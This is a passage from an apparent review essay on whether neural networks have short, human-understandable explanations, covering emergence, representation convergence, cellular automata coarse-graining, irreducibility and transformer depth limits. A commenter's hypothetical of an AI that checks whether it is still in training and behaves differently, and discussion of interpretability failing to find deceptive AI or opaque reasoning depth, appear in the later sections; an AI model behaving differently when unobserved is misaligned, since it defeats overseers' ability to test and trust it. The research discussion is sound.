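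However, neural collapse describes only how a network arranges its answers, not how it gets to them from pixels. Simon and colleagues report that a bias towards simple functions is widely believed to exist, but that researchers have made the idea precise only in highly specific settings. They do not know which kind of simplicity is involved. It might be the length of the shortest program, the size of a circuit or the size of the weights, and a network could be simple in one of these ways and still be hard to interpret.

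Another argument concerns the practicality of searching for compact representations more than whether they exist. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that biologists have learned a great deal about living things without the full access that AI researchers have to a network. Goodfire's researchers recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. As with a successful probe, this does not show that Evo 2 uses the information. The essay concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

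### Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's conditions for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues agree that what matters is the variables inside the network, but they are much less confident that language models have the right kind. In their view, the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

1. Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation that has a shorter description.
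2. Criticality: a rapid or discontinuous change, like a phase transition in physics, produces an organisation that calls for a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms compressed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a set of building blocks, an internal "alphabet", in which to encode regularities.
5. Generalisation: abilities that come from one task help with different tasks.

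A sudden improvement alone does not make an ability emergent. A program may fail until someone adds its last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence.

How much evidence a claim of emergence needs depends on where the system's complexity comes from. Krakauer and colleagues call emergence "knowledge-out" when complex behaviour comes from simple parts that interact in simple ways. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how its atoms are bonded, and nobody designed or selected it to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the complexity comes from a complex environment, as it does in brains, economies and language models. Learning adjusts each part individually, so an impressive ability may simply be what the training put there. Flocks of birds show that emergence is still possible in such systems. Each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction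 and stays close to them, and the flock avoids obstacles. But to claim emergence in a knowledge-in system, researchers have to identify both the local mechanism and the global property.

This distinction also weakens the analogy between language models and Rule 30, because much of a language model's complexity comes from its training text, which people can study separately.

For language models, Krakauer and colleagues require at a minimum that someone identify coarse-grained variables that drive the behaviour and "screen off" the details beneath them. Anyone who knows the values of these variables can then predict the behaviour without knowing the weights and activations. GPT-J's helix partly meets this requirement, because on addition it had most but not all of the effect of the full state.

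Krakauer and colleagues judge the existing evidence provocative but incomplete. Of the three kinds of claim they consider, one concerns sudden jumps in ability and another concerns abilities that nobody trained for. Both assume that the abilities are new and general, that smaller models lack them, that nobody could have predicted them and that the models are not drawing on memorised text. Krakauer and colleagues found none of these assumptions conclusively verified. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have since ruled out memorised solutions in at least some cases, because nobody had solved those problems before. The proofs are evidence about behaviour, however, and do not show what variables the models use.

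The third kind of claim is that models form an internal picture of the world, as a small network called Othello-GPT seems to do with a game board. This claim comes closest to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, but they think the evidence that the network uses its picture of the board is weak.

Krakauer and colleagues were more impressed by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on an image network. As networks grow, their error on new inputs sometimes falls, rises and then falls again. Krakauer and colleagues do not count this alone as emergence, because even simple linear regression can show the same pattern. But Guth and Ménard found that the peak in the error coincided with a reorganisation of the weights. Before the peak, a few patterns in the weights dominated and the rest fell off exponentially. Afterwards, the patterns had no characteristic scale. Krakauer and colleagues accept this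 as an emergent capability because the better performance came with a new internal structure.

They also cite a remark by Anthropic's researchers that describing a model's mechanisms faithfully apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". This counts against a compact description of a whole model, but individual capabilities could still have one. Krakauer and colleagues make a related distinction between emergent capability and emergent intelligence, which uses a few coarse-grained ideas to solve many kinds of problem. Physicists, for instance, use the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. A model might have a compact mechanism for every task and still lack intelligence in this sense if the mechanisms were unrelated, and its full description would then be a very long list of short explanations.

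### Are there explanations to extract, and could people understand them?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate two questions that optimists tend to treat as one. They answer the first with their Explanatory View Hypothesis, which is that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour that researchers can extract and understand. The ideal explanation, which they call the ur-explanation, uses the internal structures a network has learned to account for its behaviour on some range of inputs. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. For example, carrying digits gives the right sums, but it would be an unfaithful explanation of how GPT-J adds, because GPT-J uses a helix.

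Their argument adapts a well-known defence of scientific realism. According to that defence, physicists' theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if things like electrons were not at least approximately real. Similarly, networks predict well on inputs they were not trained on, so it would be a miracle if their activations did not correspond to things in the world. Training discards whatever fails, which explains why networks succeed on the training examples but not why they succeed on new ones. Wolfram's function arrays are not a counterexample, because he did not show that they could do anything useful with other kinds of input. The argument gives less support to the idea that people could understand what the activations correspond to, because a network could track something real for which nobody has a concept.

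Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not say what would falsify the hypothesis. On a loose reading, nothing could, because the complete list of a network's operations on an input amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, and every network has such a list. A testable version would say that any network that generalises well has a fairly small set of internal variables that meet three criteria, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The variables carry information about the input, the network performs worse without that information, and swapping the variables' values makes the network respond to one input as if it were another. Anthropic's researchers made such a swap when they replaced Texas with California. A network that generalised well without any such variables would refute this version.

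The second question is whether people could understand what they extracted. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the claim that they could. The strong form covers everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class", and the weak form covers most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either form is true, but they think interpretability research can succeed only if some version is.

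"Alien concepts", which matter to a network's computation but which no explanation could convey to a person, would defeat the principle. A single important one would refute the strong form. To refute the weak form, such concepts would have to account for much of the important behaviour. An unfamiliar concept is not alien if it can be explained. For example, some neurons in InceptionV1 puzzled Olah and colleagues until they realised that these neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Few people would have thought of this concept, but it can be explained in one sentence.

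Neither form can be tested yet, because nobody has defined the "explanatory complexity class". Until someone does, a defender can say that an awkward case falls outside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do suggest that the length of an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of inputs. For GPT-J, which has six billion weights, a limit equal to the square root of the number of weights would allow about 77,000 characters, the length of a long article. But a limit equal to the number of weights divided by its base-2 logarithm would also fit the suggestion, and would allow about 185 million characters, enough to fill hundreds of books. The suggested limit therefore does not guarantee that anyone could read the explanation.

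### Do separately trained networks converge?

Alien concepts would be less of a worry if all capable systems, including people, ended up with much the same concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are moving in this direction. Huh and colleagues compared the distances between inputs as different models represent them. Suppose an image model's activations for a photograph of a wolf are close to those for a dog and far from those for a bus. If a language model shows the same pattern for descriptions of the three, the two models agree. They found that this agreement increases as image and language models get larger. They hypothesize that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of the reality behind both pictures and text.

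Wolfram, by contrast, got a different rule array from almost every run. The two findings are compatible because they concern different levels of description. Swapping two neurons in the same layer of an ordinary network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 such arrangements. Two networks can therefore look completely different weight by weight and still represent every input in the same way. A comparison of distances ignores such differences, whereas Wolfram was looking at the arrays themselves. This does not show that his arrays were equivalent, since a cell's position in an array matters and cells cannot be swapped freely.

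Simon and colleagues report that image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. They also report that networks with different starting weights, sizes, training data and objectives form similar representations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to and that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. Simon and colleagues also cite *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure.

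*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a more basic problem, because it found high similarity between models that had not been trained. The study compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, using a measure called CKA. CKA measures how similar a model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then scores how well two models' patterns of similarity match, with 1 as a perfect match. Trained models scored 0.612, but models with random weights scored 0.864. A shared architecture can therefore produce a high score without any learning. The trained models may still have learned something in common, since random networks may agree only on superficial properties of the input, but the score alone does not show which kind of agreement the trained models have.

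The study also found that the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. It concludes that language models share a representation of their input but reason about it differently. If so, convergence in representations is poor evidence that the models share algorithms.

Olah and colleagues had asked for stricter evidence in 2020. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same pictures, so features in two networks may correlate strongly and still differ in an important way. They wanted researchers to work out what particular features do, find the same features in several models, and then check that the same pattern of weights connects them. If researchers failed to find such matches, the models could still be explained, but interpretability would take more work because an explanation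 of one model might not carry over to the next.

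## The view that explanation comes in degrees

Someone who holds the third view can accept that a short description may predict some of what a network does very well, even if no shortcut reproduces all of it. The Clock algorithm, for example, covers two-digit addition but not GPT-J's mistakes. Whether it explains the model's arithmetic depends on which facts one wants to predict, how accurately, and how much work one is willing to do.

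Cellular automata gave Wolfram the idea of irreducibility, and they also provide the clearest evidence that a system can be irreducible in detail but predictable in other respects.

### Coarse-graining cellular automata

If nature is full of irreducible processes, physicists might seem to have no choice but to give up on solvable models and run simulations. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that this assumes a need for infinitely precise predictions, when people usually want only coarse-grained information. They tested the idea on Wolfram's 256 rules. Their method has three steps:

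1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a map P that turns each block into a single summary cell. P has to discard some information, but it may not give every block the same value.
3. Look for a rule g on the summary cells that does in one step what the original rule does in N steps.

Let x, y and z be three neighbouring blocks, and let F(x, y, z) be the contents of the middle block after N steps of the original rule. (No other blocks matter, because an influence travels at most one cell per step.) The condition is

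P(F(x, y, z)) = g(P(x), P(y), P(z))

for every possible x, y and z. The left side runs the original rule and then summarises. The right side summarises first and then runs the simpler rule. When the two always agree, mathematicians say that the operations commute, and anyone who wants only the summary can forget the original cells and run g for as long as they like.

Rule 146, one of the two rules in Wolfram's first rule array, produces patterns that look random. A black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black only if exactly one neighbour is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and summarised each block as a single cell, which was black only when all three cells in the block were black. The summary cells follow Rule 128, a much simpler rule in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one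 step earlier.

One can check this by working backwards. Suppose three adjacent cells are black after a step of Rule 146. They cannot all have been white before it, because the middle one would then have had two white neighbours and stayed white. So at least one was black, and since a black cell survives only between two black neighbours, its neighbours were black too. Applying the same reasoning to each of the three cells in turn shows that all three, and the cell on either side, were black. Three black cells in a row therefore always come from five one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. Those nine cells make up the three blocks that Rule 128 takes as input.

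Someone running Rule 146 has to make 90,600 cell updates to find out whether a given block will be all black after 300 steps, while someone who knows about Rule 128 only has to check whether 603 cells in the first row are all black.

But the summary discards a lot, because seven of the eight possible blocks count as white. In a random starting row, one block in eight is all black, and three steps later only one in 512 is. The prediction is always correct, but it soon becomes "white" almost everywhere, so people learn very little from it. *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, by Weeks, Polack and Stepney, therefore uses mutual information, a measure of how many bits one variable reveals about another, to relate coarse-grainings to the structure that emerges in an automaton.

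Other summaries keep more of what people would care about. Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic, in which each black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Counting the cars in each block of two gives three kinds of summary cell, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. The summary cells also follow a rule of their own.

### Which rules yielded and which resisted

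Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with the versions of them that swap left and right or black and white. Rule 30 is Wolfram's main example of irreducibility. Rule 90, by contrast, coarse-grains to itself if one replaces each pair of cells by its sum modulo 2. Wolfram's classification puts Rule 154 among the rules with repetitive or nested patterns, so whether they found a coarse-graining did not depend only on how complicated a rule's pattern looks.

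Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed to coarse-grain the 16 rules only because computers were too slow. There are 14 possible maps to two colours with blocks of two cells, 65,534 with blocks of four, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ with blocks of seven. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a search that abandons a partly built map as soon as it breaks the condition. The search covered all the two-colour cases up to blocks of seven on a laptop. It found 56 new pairs of rules, but in more than half of them the simpler rule turns the whole row one colour. None of the new pairs needed blocks of seven, and the search found no coarse-graining for any of the 16 rules. Nobody has a method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size, so these rules are in the same position as Bedau's R pentomino.

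Some of the rules that can be coarse-grained are capable of universal computation, meaning that from a suitable starting row they can carry out any computation that a computer can. No general method can answer every question about the long-run behaviour of such a rule. Rule 110 is universal, yet it coarse-grains to Rule 0, under which every cell turns white at once. This works because Rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so a summary cell that is black only for this sequence is always white after the starting row. This prediction about a universal system is reliable but trivial, as Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) acknowledge in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

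Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in Albert and Culik's universal automaton, which has 14 colours and a rule that is only partly specified. They filled the gaps in the rule with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged. When cells are grouped in blocks of two, the automaton coarse-grains to one with four colours in which nothing ever changes. The coarse-grained version keeps three kinds of persistent structure and omits the more complicated activity.

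With blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules can be coarse-grained to two colours. This surprised Israeli and Goldenfeld, because the condition is so strict. A block of two cells has four possible states, and only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour rules can be coarse-grained this way. They propose that so many of the 256 succeed because the rule for blocks contains very little information for its size. For blocks of four, its table has 4,096 entries of four bits each, but all of them follow from the eight bits that define the original rule. A system with so little information cannot be complicated at every scale, and they conjecture that almost every automaton simplifies at a large enough scale. They have numerical evidence for this but no proof.

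This explanation does not apply to language models, which have billions of separately adjusted weights instead of eight bits. Israeli and Goldenfeld limited their 2004 conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. But their condition does have a counterpart in networks. In GPT-J, the layers that combine *a* and *b* correspond to F, reading off the helix corresponds to P, and adding the angles corresponds to g. The two sides of the equation agree only approximately in GPT-J, whereas Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact agreement.

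### Does irreducibility guarantee unpredictability?

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that irreducibility rules out only predictions that meet the highest possible standards. Wolfram never defined "as many steps of computation" precisely, so Tabatabaei Ghomi considers each possible meaning in turn.

The first possibility is that irreducibility comes from the halting problem. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. But many separate methods could still each work for a broad class of programs, and scientists do not expect one theory to predict everything.

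A process could instead be defined as irreducible if no other algorithm's work grows more slowly as the problem gets larger. That comparison is only decisive for very large problems. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of counting bacteria that divide once per generation. One can add the new bacteria one by one, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations, or double the total n times. Doubling is eventually faster, but a clumsily written version of it is slower than adding one by one for roughly the first ten generations.

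On a third reading, a process is irreducible if predicting its outcome is an NP-hard problem, a kind of problem for which nobody knows an efficient exact method. An example is finding the shortest tour through 100 towns. People solve such problems approximately every day, for example by accepting a tour slightly longer than the shortest.

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that predictions should be judged on a scale, since actual predictions are never perfect. One such scale is meteorologists' Brier score. For each day, one takes the probability the forecaster gave to each outcome, subtracts 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, squares the result, and adds up the squares. The score is the average of these sums over all days. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 2. Suppose two forecasters predict rain every day for ten days, and it rains on six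 of them. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 60% each day scores 0.48, and one who gives it 90% scores 0.66. The second would have scored better by giving it 50% every day, which scores 0.5.

This is a problem for Bedau's definition of weak emergence. If "only by simulation" refers to perfect prediction, every physical system is weakly emergent, and the term no longer distinguishes some physical systems from others. If it refers to good but imperfect prediction, irreducibility does not guarantee that simulation is necessary.

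The argument does show that irreducibility alone does not imply unpredictability, but it does not show that a good approximation exists. For Rule 30's centre column, a forecaster who gives black and white 50% each scores 0.5, and no known method does reliably better at distant cells without about as much work as running the rule. Approximation can also be hard in itself. If the distances between towns can be arbitrary numbers, no efficient method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest one, unless efficient exact methods exist for all such problems.

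Tabatabaei Ghomi also makes the stronger claim that irreducibility always disappears under coarse-graining, however one defines it. The work cited for this, by Israeli and Goldenfeld, does not support it. They could not coarse-grain sixteen of the rules, including Rule 30, and the example Tabatabaei Ghomi cites is the trivial coarse-graining of Rule 110 to Rule 0.

The third view also has a problem, because it needs a way to measure degrees. The philosopher Paul Hovda tried to measure how emergent a phenomenon is by the amount of computation needed to derive it. As Tabatabaei Ghomi reports, Hovda conceded that the answer may depend on the formal language and on what counts as a step. Claims that one capability is "more explainable" than another have the same weakness unless they state the vocabulary, the accuracy and the amount of computation.

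### When an imperfect summary is a real pattern

People can summarise any system in many ways, and some summaries may reflect their own interests more than the system. Israeli and Goldenfeld think that the automaton determines which summaries satisfy their condition, and that people choose among those according to their interests. But the condition allows no errors, and nearly every useful description of a network contains some.

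In the essay *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a picture of 900 dots that shows a row of alternating black and white squares, with some dots flipped at random. Dennett counts the pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. The description may consist of a simple pattern and a list of exceptions, such as the flipped dots.

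Information theory can quantify this. The dot-by-dot list takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are flipped, an efficient code can record the exceptions in about 73 bits, and describing the squares takes only a little more. With 10% flipped, the exceptions take about 422 bits, and with 25%, about 730. At 50%, they take the full 900, and nothing remains of the pattern. An imperfect summary can therefore describe something real to a greater or lesser degree.

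Dennett adds that two people may find different patterns in the same data, one very simple with many exceptions and the other more elaborate with few. Both people can predict successfully, and he sees no further fact that would make only one of them right. His point suits the third view because it allows several correct descriptions of a network at different levels.

However, Dennett's test is whether a description compresses the data, and a network's activations may contain compressible patterns that the network does not use. Compression, like a successful probe, is therefore not enough to establish a claim about mechanism. Researchers still have to intervene on the network to test whether it uses the pattern.

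### The replies to Park

Dennett also imagines a pattern in the Game of Life that is large enough to play chess. Nobody could work out its next move by hand from the cells, but someone who knows chess could often guess the move by assuming that the pattern will play well. A reader named Erik made a similar point in the comments on Park's essay *The limited upside of interpretability*, which argues that the most efficient way to predict a capable AI is to run it. Erik's example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. People can predict that it will win even though they cannot predict its moves without running it.

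Erik then imagined a chess program that is one large neural network. If researchers found that it searches through possible moves and gives high values to positions where it is clearly winning, they could guess that it plays well before seeing it play. Similarly, they might find that an AI checks whether it is still in a training environment and behaves very differently when they change the result of that check. Erik called this picture unrealistically optimistic, but did not see how Park's argument ruled it out.

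The example shows that a coarse fact can be predictable when the details are not. It is a less convincing case for interpretability, because people's confidence in AlphaZero comes mostly from its record. They also know its aim, since its developers trained it to win, but a language model's aims may be what researchers need to find out.

Beren, another commenter, thought that researchers might need to understand only a small part of a model. If one part makes plans and another evaluates outcomes, how the model represents chairs hardly matters for safety. Beren thought this division was most likely if people designed the architecture by hand. Park replied that a system designed by hand so thoroughly that it was predictable would probably not be very capable, which is much like Wolfram's trade-off.

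A third reader, Beth, objected that the argument would also apply to people, even though anyone can make useful predictions about a person from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed, and said the difficulty was identifying intentions from a brain or a network's internal data. That claim is much narrower than the one about irreducibility, and researchers can test it.

In a later exchange, another commenter pointed out that Park sometimes asked for predictions that are likely to hold in new conditions and sometimes for predictions guaranteed to hold. Hardly any science can offer a guarantee. Coarse-grained models transfer to new conditions badly in ecology and well in chemistry. Networks are complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are easy to repeat, as in chemistry. The same commenter objected to the concept of irreducibility because it treats predictability as a yes-or-no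 property when it is a matter of degree. The yes-or-no question is at least well defined for Rule 30 once one fixes a threshold, but the objection seems right for a model deployed in the world.

### Predictable facts and important facts

The facts people can predict may not be the ones that matter for safety. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every map they could and kept those that satisfied the condition, regardless of what the summaries described. Safety researchers have to start from a particular question, such as whether a model will deceive its users, and that question may not have a compact answer. Wolfram had the same doubt about pockets of reducibility.

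The details that a summary leaves out may also have large effects. Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish details whose influence soon dies out from those whose influence never does. Under Rule 146, replacing a block that counts as white with a different block that also counts as white can create a difference that spreads through the row without limit, while the summary stays the same.

Rare failures are harder still, because they barely change a score averaged over many cases. A description that correctly predicted a model's behaviour in 99.9999% of conversations would have a nearly perfect Brier score but still be wrong about a thousand conversations in every billion. Those could include the only ones in which the model does serious harm. One of Park's readers made the related objection to Erik that a method that detects the kinds of misbehaviour researchers can already imagine may miss other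 kinds.

The essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* accepts much of this. It argues that, without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor purely behavioural methods will provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence. It still supports investing in interpretability, because partial understanding can improve the safeguards on less powerful systems. This fits the third view, but it means giving up the hope that a good explanation would be enough to certify a model as safe.

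Some coarse facts exclude rare events completely. Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can only be what is left of a longer run. One can prove this for every starting row from the eight entries in the rule's table. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found GPT-J's helix by measurement, and measurements on some inputs cannot exclude a failure on others.

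## What mathematical results say about short explanations of networks

A proof that capable networks have no short explanations, or that they must have them, would settle much of the dispute. Both sides have results that seem close to such a proof.

### The complexity gap theorem

Kolmogorov complexity is the usual mathematical measure of how short a description can be. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on every input. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because one can add a translator to the program. No general method can calculate K, but the length of any program that computes f is an upper limit on K(f).

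In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats a network as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. Rao measures the complexity K of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c depends only on the programming language, then g differs from f on at least one input (the complexity gap theorem). If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

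This theorem, which Cheng cites, follows almost directly from the definition and guarantees an error on only one input. Suppose a model gave arbitrary wrong answers to 100 of the 10,000 two-digit sums. An exact description would need the rule for addition plus about 1,600 bits to list the mistakes, but the rule alone would still be right 99% of the time. Rao distinguishes the worst error on any input from the average error on typical inputs, and the theorem barely constrains the average.

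Rao also considers functions that assign a random yes or no to each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits. Any explanation shorter than about 18% of the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs, because there are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of up to k bits and each has a tiny chance of matching three-quarters of a random table. Rao states the theorem for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is false, because a program of about 19% of the table's length can already match three-quarters of it. The corrected theorem still shows that random tables are hard to summarise, but a network that generalises has learned something other than a random table.

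Rao also has a result about smooth functions, whose output changes only a little when the input does. One can approximate such a function by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and listing one value for each. With ten inputs between 0 and 1, an output that changes no faster than the input, and a permitted error of 0.1, this takes about a trillion cubes. Rao concludes that models with many inputs are particularly hard to explain. But the average of ten numbers is also a smooth function, and it can be described in a few words. The method gives a description length that is enough for any such function, but a particular network may have a much shorter description.

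### Short recipes that explain nothing

AlphaZero learned its board games without any training data. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, points out that running a short program with the right random seed reproduces every weight in the network. The program contains the rules of the games and the learning algorithm. A language model can be reproduced in a similar way, but the program has to include the training text, which is usually much longer than the list of weights.

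AlphaZero's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore small. The gap theorem rules out only exact explanations shorter than the recipe, so an exact account of how AlphaZero evaluates positions could run to hundreds of pages without contradicting it. Someone who followed the recipe would have a copy of AlphaZero but still wouldn't know how the network chooses a move. Besides being short, an explanation has to describe what the finished network does and let people make predictions without a huge amount of work.

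Kolmogorov complexity also fails to separate structure from noise. A long string of random digits has nearly the highest complexity possible, although "it is random" covers everything important about it. Random strings score low on a related measure, sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. The Alignment Research Center essay suggests that a series of programs might capture AlphaZero's structure, starting with the short, slow recipe, followed by longer programs that run faster. This is a guess, and the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

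### How many steps a transformer can take

Irreducibility concerns long runs, such as the million steps that lead to Rule 30's millionth row. A standard transformer cannot carry out a long run before it produces a token, because it goes through its layers only once. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit by breaking a network into operations on at most two numbers and looking for the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because pairs can be added at the same time. For one token, the chain has at most 4,490 steps in Google's smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 in the largest.

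Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations in a token's residual stream, S is the length of the text in tokens, and each logarithm is rounded up. For GPT-J adding two numbers, the formula gives about 2,000 steps. The model performs some 12 billion operations per token, but almost all of them happen in parallel.

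Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what this means for inputs of any length. They compare transformers with logic circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as And, Or and Not, and have nothing to do with circuits in the interpretability sense. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that logic circuits of a fixed depth can solve, if they may also use gates that take a majority vote and if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small logic circuit. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the combined circuit. (The proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length.)

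Some easy problems seem to lie outside TC⁰. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and shuffles them repeatedly. Anyone can find the ball by following one shuffle at a time, but complexity theorists expect that no logic circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can do so for every number of shuffles. Nobody has proved this, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that it is still open whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time limited by some power of the input length.

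Transformers can solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that the gain depends on how many tokens the transformer can write. If the number of tokens grows with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can keep track of the cups as they are swapped. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

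For the proof, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. It finds the symbol at the machine's current position by adding up the past moves, locating the machine's last visit to that position, and retrieving what the machine wrote then. The construction needs idealised attention and slightly modified layers. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

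These results rule out one version of the irreducibility view. If a model reliably answers some type of question in a single token, however long the question, then a shallow parallel computation gives the answer, so the model cannot be simulating a process that has no parallel shortcut. For some automata, including Rule 110, predicting a long run is as hard as any problem in P, so no transformer can do it in one token for runs of every length unless TC⁰ equals P. Wolfram's 59-layer network got complicated automaton patterns wrong, which is consistent with this.

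But a shallow computation may need a long description. A lookup table is extremely shallow, but describing it means listing every entry. Wolfram's definition of irreducibility also concerns the total amount of work, and there may be no way to reproduce the result of 12 billion mostly parallel operations with fewer operations. The depth results don't address this kind of irreducibility.

Reasoning models can exceed the limit on depth by writing more text. A model that writes a million tokens can perform about a million times as many sequential steps as one that writes a single token. With unlimited text and suitable weights, it can simulate any Turing machine, so no general method can predict whether it will ever finish. A long piece of reasoning can therefore be irreducible even if the computation behind each token has a short explanation. The reasoning does leave a record, because a standard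 transformer's late layers can pass results back to its early layers only through the text it writes.

Other architectures can take many more steps without writing readable text. DiffusionGemma revises a whole block of text over many passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its longest chain of steps at up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding standard model if people cannot interpret what passes between the steps, but at only 1.1 times if they can. Looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, can perform any deterministic computation that written reasoning makes possible, in the same number of iterations, according to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025). Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning whose chain exceeded 17,000 steps. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth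 of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

Even if a network has a small circuit for some behaviour, finding it may be impractical. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem for MLPs without attention. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output by itself as the whole network does. The basic problem is to find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for a given network and input. A candidate is easy to check by running it, but a network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten.

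Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, as is finding the shortest tour through a set of towns. Their proofs translate a known hard problem into a network, with weights chosen so that a small circuit exists exactly when the original problem has a solution. The search remains intractable even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be guaranteed close to the smallest. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because checking even one candidate may mean going through exponentially many inputs.

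A less ambitious search, which removes neurons one at a time until the output changes, is easy. The neurons present just before the change form a sufficient circuit. The last one removed is essential to it, but the others may be superfluous. For example, if two neurons cancel each other out, removing either one may change the output even though removing both would not, so a method that tests them one at a time keeps both. Adolfi and colleagues think current automated methods mostly solve this easier problem, which would explain why the circuits they find often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

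These results concern the worst case and do not imply that small circuits are rare. The networks in the proofs were constructed to encode puzzles rather than trained. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they read the experiments so far as evidence against this. Even so, the basic problem can be translated into logical satisfiability, which existing software often handles well in practice despite the same worst-case difficulty. Researchers can also guess what form a representation takes and test the guess, as with GPT-J's helix, instead of searching blindly through sets of neurons.

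Cryptography suggests that the worst case could be even more severe. According to the Alignment Research Center essay, most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means scrambling programs so that, if two equally long programs behave identically, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If someone scrambled a network this way, studying its weights could be hopeless, though nobody has shown that ordinary training does this. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid the problem by watching structure form during training.

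### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible logic circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs.

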